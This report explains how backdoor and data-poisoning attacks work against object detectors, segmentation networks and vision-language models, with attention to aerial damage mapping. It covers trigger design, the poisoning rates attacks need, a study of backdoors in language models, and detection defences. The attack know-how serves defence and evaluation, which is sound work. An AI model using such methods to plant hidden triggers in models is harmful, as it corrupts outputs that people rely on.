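A detector draws a box around each object and names its class. Whether a box counts as correct depends on its class and on how well it overlaps the true box:

overlap = area shared by both boxes / total area they cover together.

A common threshold is 0.5. Developers usually sum up a detector's performance as mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms.

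BadDet, by Chan, Dong and colleagues in 2022, was the first systematic study of backdoors in object detectors. It defined four attacks, in which a trigger makes the detector detect an object that isn't there, misclassify the object carrying the trigger, misclassify every object in the image, or miss an object.

*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) retested the attack that changes a single object's class and found a serious flaw that the usual success rate had hidden. A detector can draw two boxes around the same vehicle, one labelled "bus" and the other "car". Earlier studies counted this as a success because the attacker's label was present, even though the correct label was too.

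The team then built a stronger attack, BadDet+, which adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the model still finds the true class of an object with a trigger. These are the results on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, for three detectors:

| Attack and detector | Attacker's class found | True class still found | Clean score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet, FCOS | 99.5% | 75.9% | 39.2, 36.1 |
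| BadDet, Faster R-CNN | 99.5% | 44.7% | 37.0, 35.0 |
| BadDet, DINO | 99.3% | 58.3% | 50.4, 46.1 |
| BadDet+, FCOS | 99.3% | 2.8% | 39.2, 38.2 |
| BadDet+, Faster R-CNN | 99.5% | 3.2% | 37.0, 36.2 |
| BadDet+, DINO | 97.3% | 1.5% | 50.4, 44.7 |

Suppose an agency counts vehicles by counting detection boxes, and 50 cars carry a trigger that makes the detector label them as buses. With BadDet on FCOS, the detector would report about 50 buses and 38 cars, and an official who checked the total against the photographs would find 38 vehicles too many. With BadDet+, the total would be about right and only the classes would be wrong.

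The attack that makes objects vanish is more useful for corrupting a count. BadDet+ hid 97% to 98.5% of the objects that carried the trigger, while scores on clean images fell by about 1 point for FCOS and Faster R-CNN and 6 for DINO. Earlier methods that altered only the training data hid 29% to 62% of objects on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but two of them hid more than 97% on DINO, so altering the data alone can sometimes be enough.

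BadDet+ assumes a much more powerful attacker than a dishonest labeller. Dunnett and colleagues poisoned 50% of the training images and also changed the training program, which an attacker could do only as a contractor or a supplier of finished models. BadDet+ was also less effective than the original BadDet on traffic signs when the target was YOLOv5, another popular detector.

An official looking at the results would see a lorry in the photograph with no box around it, or a road marked clear although a vehicle blocks it. Reviewers are more likely to catch a false box than a missing one, because a false box draws their attention. To find objects the model missed, someone has to search the parts of the picture where it found nothing.

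None of these detector experiments used aerial images. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed the attack in *OOBA* for aerial and satellite images and tested it on two standard collections, NWPU VHR-10 and DIOR. The attack can change an object's class or shift its box. To teach the model the shift, the attacker moves the boxes in the poisoned labels to include some background. According to Huang and colleagues, the extra background also helps the model learn the backdoor for tiny objects, which are common in aerial images. They report better attack performance than earlier methods.

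A shifted box can put a building in the wrong place without changing the total. If a box moves sideways by a fraction s of its length, its overlap with the true box is (1 − s)/(1 + s). A shift of one third gives an overlap of 0.5, which still counts as correct in a standard test, so a box around a 12-metre house could be 4 metres off and pass. A shift of half the length reduces the overlap to 0.33, which counts as one missed building and one false alarm. An official would see the right number of damaged buildings on the street, but perhaps with one marker over the neighbour's garden. This attack wouldn't move buildings on CLARKE's maps, because CLARKE takes their outlines from a separate map.

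### A label for every pixel

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so it is well suited to mapping the edge of a flood. Dräger and colleagues tested their wavelet trigger on Vaihingen, a set of aerial photographs of a German town, and Zurich Summer, a set of satellite images. They again poisoned 30% of the training data. Four networks misclassified 85% to 90% of the pixels in altered test images. Their scores on unaltered images, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 0.7 to 7.4 points. Each test set had only five large images, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

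The white square was a much less effective trigger, with 9% to 42% of pixels mislabeled. The lower end of that range may be little more than the networks' normal error rate. The wavelet trigger covers the whole image, but a small patch in one corner has little effect on how the network labels a river at the other end.

In the Zurich images, the trigger made the model label water as railway because railway came next in the list of classes. An official would notice a railway in the shape of a lake, but water labeled as bare soil would be easier to miss because it would look like a dry patch inside the flood outline.

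The size of that patch depends on how the software divides the map. The researchers trained their networks on squares of 256 × 256 pixels. At Vaihingen's resolution of 9 centimetres, each square is about 23 metres wide, roughly one house and its garden. At Zurich's 62 centimetres, it is about 159 metres wide, or 2.5 hectares. In a suburb with ten homes per hectare, one altered square could remove about 25 homes from the mapped flood area. If the software handles each square separately, the false dry patch would have straight edges along the square's borders, which real floods rarely have.

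Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, studied a wider range of attacks on BDD100K, a collection of street scenes photographed from cars. They turned cars into people, cars into road, road into cars and pavement into road. Their attacker alters a small proportion of the training images and labels without access to the training process. The ranges here cover all four attacks, and the clean score measures how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones:

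| Network | Attack success rate | Clean score before | Clean score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 93.2% to 98.4% | 63.2 | 62.6 to 63.1 |
| DeepLabV3 | 90.5% to 95.9% | 60.6 | 57.4 to 58.7 |
| PSPNet | 90.9% to 97.8% | 58.9 | 49.1 to 57.8 |

The paper's description of clean performance as largely preserved is fair for ConvNeXt-T, which lost at most 0.6 points. PSPNet lost nearly 10 points in the worst case, and a buyer with a reliable earlier score would have good reason to ask why.

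Success also depended on the class under attack. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make the model label other objects as road, the success rate was 94% for cars, 79% for buses and 75% for people, but only 1% for trains. They attribute the low rate for trains to the small number of trains in the data, which gave the model few poisoned examples to learn from. A rare kind of building might be similarly hard to hide in a damage survey, though CLARKE's balanced sampling of damage classes could partly offset this difficulty for an attacker.

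Two narrower attacks would be particularly hard for a tester to detect. One affected only the car in the picture that carried the trigger, and succeeded about 90% of the time when it targeted a single car. The other needed both the trigger and a second condition, here a red car, so a tester who had found the trigger and tried it on a blue car would see nothing wrong. It succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases.

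Street scenes are only indirect evidence about floods. Cars in them are often large and seen from the side, while drone images show roofs and muddy water from above. The change from pavement to road most closely resembles a false flood outline, because both involve broad surfaces without a fixed shape.

### Triggers in the file and triggers on the ground

The white square and the wavelet pattern were digital triggers, which the researchers added to the image files. To use one against an agency, an attacker would need access to the files before they reach the model. A physical trigger is an object at the scene. Anyone who can get there can place one, but they can't control exactly how the camera records it.

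DETOUR measured how much the trigger's position matters for the DETR detector, again with COCO photographs. The attacker is a supplier who controls the training and poisons 30% of the images to make the detector misclassify objects, or 70% to make it miss them. Liu and colleagues first trained models with the trigger always in the same corner. Averaged over six attack goals, the backdoor worked 94.4% of the time with the trigger in that corner but only 20.5% when they moved it around the whole picture.

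They then photographed a mug from several angles and pasted it into training images at different sizes and positions. The average success rate across the picture rose to 91.4%. It was 99.6% for the attack that creates objects, which would show an official vehicles around the trigger on an otherwise empty road. Scores on clean images fell by 0.1 to 7.8 points from 72.2. The success rates for class changes are lenient, because the formula in the paper's appendix counts a whole picture as a success if one box is wrong.

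Distance changes the trigger's size in the image. When the team trained a model on a trigger of one size and then doubled that size, the attack's success rate fell from 87% to about 70%. At a fifth of the original size, it was below 10%. A drone changes the trigger's apparent size whenever it changes altitude. If each pixel covers 2 centimetres of ground, an object half a metre wide is 25 pixels across and a mug is about 5. At twice the altitude, the half-metre object is about 12 pixels across, or about 3 if software then shrinks the image to a quarter of its width. At UC Merced's resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, a mug would be smaller than a single pixel, and Brewer's white square would have to be 7.5 metres wide on the ground.

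Viewing angle also matters. From directly above, a mug is mostly a ring with a handle, so photographs of its side would be poor preparation for a mapping flight. A flat sheet's shape changes less with angle, although the sheet can still appear at any rotation. Stitching frames into a map adds uncertainty, because the software may cut through a small object or use a frame in which something covers it.

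Light is harder to plan for, because a white sheet in deep shade can be as dark as asphalt in full sun. Liu and colleagues list changing light, printing and partial covering among the reasons faint blended triggers fail outdoors, but they pasted their own trigger, a mug, into the pictures digitally. In 2022, Xu and colleagues called physical backdoors in Earth observation an open question and named light, distortion and shadow as the difficulties.

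The best physical evidence among these studies comes from traffic signs. Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on images with digitally added triggers, then tested them on photographs of real signs with a physical version of the trigger. For the attack that makes detectors miss signs, success fell from 93–98% on digital images to 60–85% on real signs, depending on the detector. For the attack that makes them misclassify signs, it fell from 92–98% to 68–90%. Those rates are still high enough to be dangerous, but the attack would probably be harder to carry out with a trigger on a roof seen from the air, because a road camera sees signs upright and from fairly close.

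A physical backdoor is also a roundabout way to fake damage, since a tarpaulin can do that without poisoned training data. It is more useful for hiding a vehicle or a damaged building from the model with an object that looks harmless, though anyone who opened the photograph would still clearly see the vehicle or the damage.

### Models that describe footage in words

A vision-language model takes in a picture and answers in text, such as a short description of a flooded street. Most backdoors in these models tie a trigger to an answer that the attacker chose before training. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) presents a backdoor that lets the attacker choose the answer after training.

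The poisoned examples each contain a small second picture, and the caption describes that picture instead of the main one. Because the second picture keeps changing, the model can't memorise one false caption and instead learns to describe whatever picture is inserted and ignore the rest. After training, the attacker can choose a new false description, find a picture that matches it and disguise that picture as faint noise or a meaningless patch. The disguise also matters for the experiment, because even an unpoisoned model may describe an inserted picture that is plainly visible.

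Lin and colleagues worked mainly with LLaVA-1.6, an open model, which they fine-tuned on 3,500 captioned pictures. They tested it on everyday photographs from the Flickr8k and Flickr30k collections, using triggers they had kept out of the training. They report that the attack had high success rates and that the model still described clean pictures normally. The attacker contributes a few poisoned pictures and captions and doesn't control the training, but must still alter the image that the model later describes.

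The study didn't use drone footage. The equivalent in a flood would be a report that a bridge is open, accompanied by a photograph that shows its middle span missing. An emergency manager who received only the text would have no box or outline to check. In the next flood, the attacker could have the same model report something else without poisoning it again.

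## How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Many of the backdoors that worked well in the laboratory required the attacker to alter 30% to 70% of the training images. Few people could alter that many, and backdoors have worked much less well in tests with tighter limits on the attacker.

### Military vehicles

TNO, a Dutch applied-research organisation, tested the BadDet attack that makes a detector misclassify every object in an image (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025, *AutoDetect*). The researchers gathered 1,456 public images showing 2,438 civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. To poison an image, they blended a small patch into its top-left corner and relabelled its objects as military trucks. They then trained an older and a newer version of the YOLO detector.

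They measured accuracy on clean images with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the flooded county, 720 of the 1,180 flags were correct, so precision was 61%. With a recall of 90%, F1 is about 73%. These are TNO's results across nine patch sizes:

| Detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | F1 on clean images |
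|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3% to 28.9% | 77.4 to 86.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0% to 52.2% | 62.0 to 75.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2% to 10.0% | 87.9 to 92.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3% to 39.4% | 79.9 to 86.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1% to 49.5% | 64.6 to 76.7 |

At a poisoning rate of 20%, the attack never succeeded more than 10% of the time. The highest success rate, 52.2%, came at a poisoning rate of 40% with the largest patch, and the model's F1 score fell from 94.2 to 71.5. Testers who knew that the model used to score about 94 would notice the drop. A developer training a first model would have no earlier score for comparison, but a correctly labelled test set would still show a suspicious number of cars classified as trucks.

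Even the 52.2% may not be due to the patch. In many cases, the detectors misclassified clean images as trucks at least as frequently as images with the patch. Liezenga and colleagues therefore suspect that the large number of wrong labels caused the errors, but they leave the question open. Training another detector on the same wrong labels without the patch would have helped to answer it.

Patch size made no consistent difference. At 30%, the smallest patch gave YOLOv10's best result, 39.4%, and no other size exceeded 24.0%. An attacker who couldn't train and test copies of the model would have to guess which size to use.

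Most of the images also show vehicles from the ground, and the vehicles are fairly large in the frame, unlike in typical drone views. The study is more useful for showing that laboratory success rates don't automatically transfer than for estimating the success rate to expect with aerial images.

Poisoning more images doesn't reliably help. When Dunnett and colleagues raised the poisoning rate of an earlier attack that makes objects vanish, its success rate rose only modestly and accuracy on clean images dropped sharply. With the original BadDet attack, two of their four detectors found the true class of some objects alongside the false one even when 100% of the images were poisoned. Small objects also limit the attacker. The team made each trigger a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side and discarded triggers under 4 pixels, which rules out any object whose shorter side is under 40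 pixels. At 5 centimetres per pixel, a car 1.8 metres wide spans 36 pixels, so it is too small to carry a trigger.

Some newer results are more favourable to attackers. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success against YOLOv3 levelled off once the poisoning rate passed 0.9%, and accuracy on clean images stayed stable. That rate is a small fraction of TNO's on the same detector, although the 0.9% figure comes from a single test video.

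### Buildings in Shanghai

In *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023) assumed a more limited attacker, who could place a patch in the scene but couldn't change any labels. They trained a model to recognise whether an image contains a building, using satellite images of Shanghai from the public SpaceNet collection. The patches appeared only in training images without buildings. At test time, the researchers put them on roofs to try to make the model answer "no building".

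They made the patches in two ways. One adjusted the pixels step by step to fool a similar model (PGD), and the other used a generative adversarial network (GAN). The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the unpoisoned model's 93%:

| Poisoning rate | Images, of 3,650 | Patched images, PGD | Patched images, GAN | Clean images, PGD | Clean images, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 37 | 101% | 89% | 98% | 98% |
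| 10% | 365 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| 15% | about 548 | 97% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| 30% | 1,095 | 97% | 96% | 95% | 97% |

The most effective trigger cut accuracy by 11% relative to the baseline, from 93% to about 83%. The others barely changed accuracy, and at 30% poisoning the model with PGD patches was slightly more accurate on patched images than on clean ones.

The 11% is also doubtful evidence of a backdoor. It occurred at the lowest poisoning rate and disappeared when the researchers poisoned ten times as many images. The patches were designed to fool a similar model without any poisoning, so an unpoisoned model might have made some of the same mistakes.

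Lanier and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the failure, including that backdoors need an extremely accurate model. Other experiments count against this explanation. One of Khan and Abusaqer's backdoors worked on a model that was only 77% accurate before poisoning, and Dräger and colleagues also succeeded with imperfect aerial scene classifiers.

Another explanation is that the patch varied too much between images. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), which trained models on captioned photographs, gives this some support. With 75 poisoned images, the model learned a patch that always sat in the same corner but not one that moved around. But above about 300 images, moving the patch made the backdoor stronger. The mug that Liu and colleagues photographed from several angles also worked, though with at least 30% of the images poisoned.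 Variation could explain why 37 images achieved little, but it doesn't explain well why 1,095 failed.

The most convincing explanation is that the model could fit its training data without learning the patch. If it already gives "no building" a probability of 0.95 for an empty field, the loss is −log 0.95, or about 0.05, so adding a patch to the field leaves training almost nothing to correct. If an attacker instead puts the patch on a building and changes the label to "no building", the model might give that label a probability of 0.05. The loss is then about 3.0, nearly 60 times as large, and the model can easily reduce it by using the patch. *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on defences, likewise reports that backdoor attacks with correct labels succeed less often. A direct test would repeat the Shanghai experiment with the same patches and false labels.

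The Shanghai study is now three years old and used one kind of model. Huang and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that attacks designed for everyday photographs are poorly suited to overhead images. But their method changes the labels, so its success doesn't overturn the Shanghai result for an attacker who can only place an object on the ground.

### Number against share

The best-known evidence that a small amount of poisoned data can be enough comes from language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters each. They tried to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, using poisoned documents that each contained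 ordinary text, then the phrase, then gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter model. The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

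The three-number roof model from the previous section helps explain why. Its score was 4 × damage − 8 × trigger − 2. Suppose that the trigger's weight, the −8, starts at zero. With cross-entropy loss, training on one image changes it by

change = step size × (y − p) × trigger,

where y is 1 if the label is "damaged" and 0 if it isn't, and p is the model's probability that the roof is damaged. For an image without the trigger, the last term is zero, so the weight doesn't move. Each damaged roof with the trigger and a false "undamaged" label pushes it down. With a step size of 0.1 and the other two numbers held fixed, 29 such images bring the probability of damage below 50%. It takes 29 whether the developer has 1,000 clean images or a million.

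Unlike planting a backdoor, biasing a model against a group of homes requires more false examples than correct ones in that group. If the training data contains ten times as many correctly labelled mobile homes, an attacker needs roughly ten times as many false ones. Adding clean data therefore helps protect against bias if it covers the targeted kind of home, but it offers little protection against a backdoor.

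Real networks fall in between, because clean images also change weights that the backdoor uses. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned images worked about equally well in training sets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75 poisoned images, the attack kept working in sets of up to a million images but weakened in larger ones. Souly and colleagues also found that a backdoor slowly faded as they kept training the model on clean text.

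*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) concludes that the percentage of poisoned data alone isn't enough to compare attacks on datasets of different sizes. It kept the poisoning rate at 1% while changing the size of an image dataset, and found no consistent trend in the attacks' success.

### From language models to small image sets

The language study shows that a low poisoning rate is no reassurance, but its figure of 250 documents doesn't carry over to image classifiers. Each poisoned document contained at least 400 randomly chosen tokens (words or parts of words) of gibberish, so 250 documents gave the model at least 100,000 tokens to learn from, whereas an image classifier gets one label per image. The trigger phrase was also identical every time, while a trigger object on a roof looks different depending on light, altitude and angle.

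Developers often show a small image set to the model many times, which favours the attacker. TNO's detectors went through their training images 30 times, so 250 poisoned images would have appeared 7,500 times, although repeated images teach a model less than new ones. Souly and colleagues caution that backdoors that trigger more complex behaviour may need more poisoned data. They also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that commercial language models receive.

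Experiments on small image sets show that a few dozen poisoned images can be enough for a successful attack when the attacker can choose them carefully. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) reports a success rate of 91.8% on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images out of 50,000, and 98.4% with 500. In *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023), poisoning 30 of 4,921 face photographs gave a success rate of 95.4%. That attack hides one picture inside another so that the hidden picture appears only when the image is shrunk.

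A high percentage can also be a small number of images. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, used sunglasses, a bandana and other everyday objects as triggers for face recognition. Six of the seven objects worked more than 90% of the time, and only earrings failed, because the models relied little on the edge of the face. The attack required 15% to 25% of the training data to be poisoned. The researchers had only about 428 clean training photographs, so reaching 25% took about 143 poisoned ones.

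### In a training set of 10,000 images

The last column of the table below shows how many poisoned images each poisoning rate would mean in a set of 10,000. The second column is a better guide if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | Result | Same rate in 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language model | 250 | 0.00016% | Backdoor worked | Less than 1 |
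| Captioned photographs | 300 | 0.01% | 50% success | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.1% | 91.8% success | 10 |
| Faces, hidden pictures | 30 | 0.61% | 95.4% success | 61 |
| Faces, six everyday objects (VGG16 model) | About 143 | 25% | 98% to 100% success | 2,500 |
| Shanghai buildings, GAN | About 37 | 1% | Accuracy down 11% | 100 |
| Shanghai buildings, GAN | 1,095 | 30% | Accuracy down 4% | 3,000 |
| Vehicles, YOLOv10 | Up to 291 | 20% | 5% to 10% success | 2,000 |
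| Vehicles, both detectors | Up to 582 | 40% | 35% to 52% success | 4,000 |

The successful image attacks used 30 to 300 images, or 0.3% to 3% of a set of 10,000. The vehicle and building studies show that poisoning more images doesn't guarantee success. An agency should probably assume that a few hundred well-chosen images could plant a backdoor in a simple classifier if the attacker also controls the labels. The evidence for this is much weaker for detectors, and weaker still for an attacker who can't change the labels. Zhang and colleagues found their attacks on segmentation models highly effective with 5% of the images poisoned, or 500 in 10,000. Earlier work had typically used 10% to 20%.

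An outsider has to stage each scene and hope the agency reuses the photographs for training. If placing an object at one home takes half an hour, 50 homes take 25 hours and 2,000 take 1,000 hours. Overlapping frames could reduce the work, since 25 objects that each appear in a dozen frames yield 300 images. Those images would be repetitive, though, and developers who train on a stitched map would get only one view of each home. The attack also has to work with correct labels, as in the Shanghai study.

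Poisoning may be easier if the agency starts from a model that somebody else trained on images from the web. An outsider may be able to add hundreds of pictures and captions to such a collection without visiting any roofs, and a larger collection gives them more places to do so.

A labeller can change the labels but can seldom change the images. If 130 people divided 10,000 images equally, roughly as CLARKE's annotators divided their buildings, each would label about 77. Reaching a poisoning rate of 20% would take 26 dishonest labellers working together. A single labeller might have enough images for a backdoor, but the trigger would have to be something already in them, such as solar panels. If 5% of homes have solar panels, only about four of the 77 images would show any. A labeller who can choose their images is more dangerous, because they could pick all the homes with solar panels, or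 most of the damaged mobile homes. Assigning images at random prevents this kind of selection.

For an insider with access to the stored files, poisoning 4,000 images takes hardly more work than poisoning 40, but the risk of discovery limits how many they can poison. If 20% of the labels are visibly wrong, a reviewer who checks 50 random images has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of missing them all. If only 50 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, that chance is 78%. An insider who also runs the training can do more with the same number of images. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) found that some detectors resisted attacks that only poisoned the data, but that an attacker who also controlled the training could overcome this resistance without raising the poisoning rate.

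## Detecting poisoned images and backdoored models

A few dozen well-chosen images may be enough to plant a backdoor, and an agency would have to find them among thousands of genuine ones. It can start before training, using checks that need only the images.

### Patches that a network rebuilds badly

TNO, which ran the vehicle-detector attacks, also developed a check called AutoDetect. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Liezenga and colleagues trained the autoencoder on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. It rebuilds common things such as streets and people fairly well but makes larger errors on a pattern unlike anything in those photographs.

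A small patch hardly changes the average error over a whole image. AutoDetect therefore slides a 25×25-pixel window across a 320×320-pixel image, averages the error inside the window at each position and keeps the highest result. It flags the image if that result is unusually high compared with the windows in a set of clean images. For the vehicle pictures, this comparison required only 99 clean images.

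Liezenga and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of windows, not images, or higher. Each image has 87,616 window positions, and a single bad window is enough to flag the image, so the 95th percentile doesn't imply false alarms on 5% of clean images. An agency would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own clean images.

To test AutoDetect, the researchers made a second copy of every test image and blended a colourful patch into it. They compared methods by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Among the rivals, PAD locates patches without needing clean images, PaDiM comes from factory inspection, and TRACE examines how a trained detector responds to each image:

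| Method | Vehicles | Everyday photographs (COCO) | Everyday photographs (VOC2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.941 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| TRACE | not tested | 0.924 | 0.939 |
| PAD | 0.902 | 0.633 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.555 |

Three other factory-inspection methods did no better than chance on COCO, probably because products on an assembly line look much more alike than everyday scenes do. TRACE's own developers reported its figures, which apply to the YOLO detector. With the DETR detector, the figures were 0.846 and 0.774.

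AutoDetect's scores apply to visible patches about the size of its window. On COCO, the score fell to 0.527 for 15×15-pixel patches and 0.503 for 10×10 patches. A 10×10 patch fills only 16% of the window, so the accurately reconstructed pixels around it dilute the error. A smaller window raised the score to 0.831 for 15×15 patches, but no window size raised it above 0.632 for 10×10 patches. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a model well enough to matter, but the smallest patch had the highest success rate in one of their attack tests.

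The team doesn't expect AutoDetect to work on changes spread across the whole image, such as the wavelet trigger, and didn't test whether removing the flagged images would have prevented a backdoor. On drone images, an autoencoder trained on everyday photographs might reconstruct solar panels or a collapsed roof badly, causing AutoDetect to flag them.

### Fifty poisoned images among 10,000

Half of the images in TNO's test were poisoned. The area under the curve doesn't depend on that share, but the proportion of flags that are correct does. Take a detector that finds 90% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and apply it to 10,000 images:

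| Poisoned images | Poisoned and flagged | Clean but flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 50 | 45 | about 498 | 8% |
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0% |

With 50 poisoned images, the detector flags about 543, of which 45 are poisoned. It is as accurate as in the top row, but there are 199 clean images for every poisoned one, so even a small error rate on the clean images produces most of the flags. For the same reason, reducing false alarms helps more than finding more poisoned images. If a detector found all 50 poisoned images but still wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, 9% of its flags would be correct, compared with 47% for one that found 90% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the clean ones.

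The bottom row probably describes most agencies. If the detector would produce about 500 flags on clean data, then getting 500 flags is not evidence of an attack.

The detector still saves work because, at two minutes per image, reviewers need about 18 hours for the flagged images and 333 hours for the whole set. Reviewers can easily see a wrong label or a bright patch once they open the image, but clean-label poisoning is harder to recognise. *SAGE* cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of those with subtle changes and unchanged labels. At that rate, reviewers would recognise about six of the 45 poisoned images and return 39 to the training set. With the five that the detector missed, 44 poisoned images would remain, more than the 30 used in a successful attack on face recognition.

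### Comparison with verified examples

*SAGE* (October 2026) describes a way to find clean-label poisoning without relying on reviewers to inspect every flag. It needs a verified set, which is a small collection of independently checked examples. Most earlier methods use only clean examples in this set, often 100 to 1,000 of them. In its main tests on CIFAR-10, SAGE used 22 examples, with two clean images from each of the ten classes plus two images known to be poisoned.

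A separate network, trained on a different set of photographs, turns every image into a list of features. SAGE then compares each unchecked image with the verified ones:

score = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …), where w = e^(τs).

Here s is the similarity between the unchecked image and a verified one, with a maximum of 1. The value g is 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number τ controls how strongly the closest matches count. SAGE removes images that score at least 0.5.

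Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones. Its score is 0.83, because the exponential gives each poisoned example about 49 times the weight of a clean one. If the similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.7, the score would be 0.27 and SAGE would keep the image.

The researchers poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and compared SAGE with three other defences. Deep k-NN removes images whose label differs from that of most similar images, Meta-Sift discards the 1,000 that it ranks as least likely to be clean, and EPIC drops images that remain isolated from the others during training. These are averages over 20 trials of gradient matching at a medium strength:

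| Defence | Images removed | Poisoned images removed | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

The removal counts are better evidence than the success rates, because something other than the removals probably differed between the defended and undefended models. Deep k-NN left 461 poisoned images in place, yet the attack success rate fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy also fell by almost five points, although Deep k-NN had removed less than half a percent of the data.

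SAGE is clearly ahead on the removal counts. In all nine CIFAR-10 settings, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average, but 35% to 51% of the images it removed were clean. In the table's setting, it wrongly removed about 0.8% of the clean images. If it did equally well on 10,000 images with 50 poisoned, it would flag about 132 images, 48 of them poisoned.

It did less well on Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, where it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. It also left some backdoors partly working. Four clean-label backdoors that had succeeded 90% to 94% of the time still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time after cleaning.

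Before using SAGE, an agency would have to find two poisoned images. If 50 of 10,000 are poisoned, inspectors opening images at random would need to examine about 400 on average to come across two, and they would have to recognise both. SAGE therefore suits an agency that has already uncovered part of an attack. The clean examples also need to cover every class. With randomly picked examples, SAGE wrongly removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 when the classes were balanced. For a damage survey, it would be sensible to include each common type of building as well as each damage class.

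SAGE's feature network was trained on everyday photographs, and its developers warn that performance may drop on other kinds of images. They didn't test aerial images or what happens if somebody mistakenly certifies a poisoned image as clean.

### Features inside the trained model

Other checks use the suspect model. A developer trains it on the unverified data, then examines the features the model computes for each training image. A backdoored model gives poisoned and genuine images the same label for different reasons, and this difference often appears in the features even when it is hard to see in the pixels.

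Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a score. The developer takes all the images with one label, calculates their average features, m, and finds the direction v along which their features vary most. With f(x) as the features of image x,

score = ((f(x) − m) · v)².

The dot product gives the image's distance from the average along v, and squaring it makes both directions count equally. Suppose 95 genuine images labelled "undamaged" lie around 0 along some direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and five poisoned ones lie at 12. The poisoned images add so much variation along this direction that it becomes v. The average is 0.6, so a genuine image at 0 scores 0.36 and a poisoned one scores about 130.

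Tran and colleagues proved that the score separates the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. If σ is 1, the proof requires a distance of about 11 when 5% of the class is poisoned and about 24.5 when 1% is poisoned. The score may work at shorter distances, but fewer poisoned images are generally harder to separate.

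On CIFAR-10, the team added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a trigger to one class, removed the highest-scoring images and retrained the model. In most runs, ten or fewer poisoned images remained. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a model trained on clean data.

That result required removing many genuine images. The developer doesn't know which class is poisoned, so the method removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images from every class. With 250 poisoned images and ten classes, it removes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them genuine.

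*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that divides the images in each class into two groups with similar features. In a test on handwritten digits, 10% of them poisoned, it separated poisoned from genuine images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for grouping the raw pixels. The method also worked when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, which suggests that natural variety within a class need not prevent detection.

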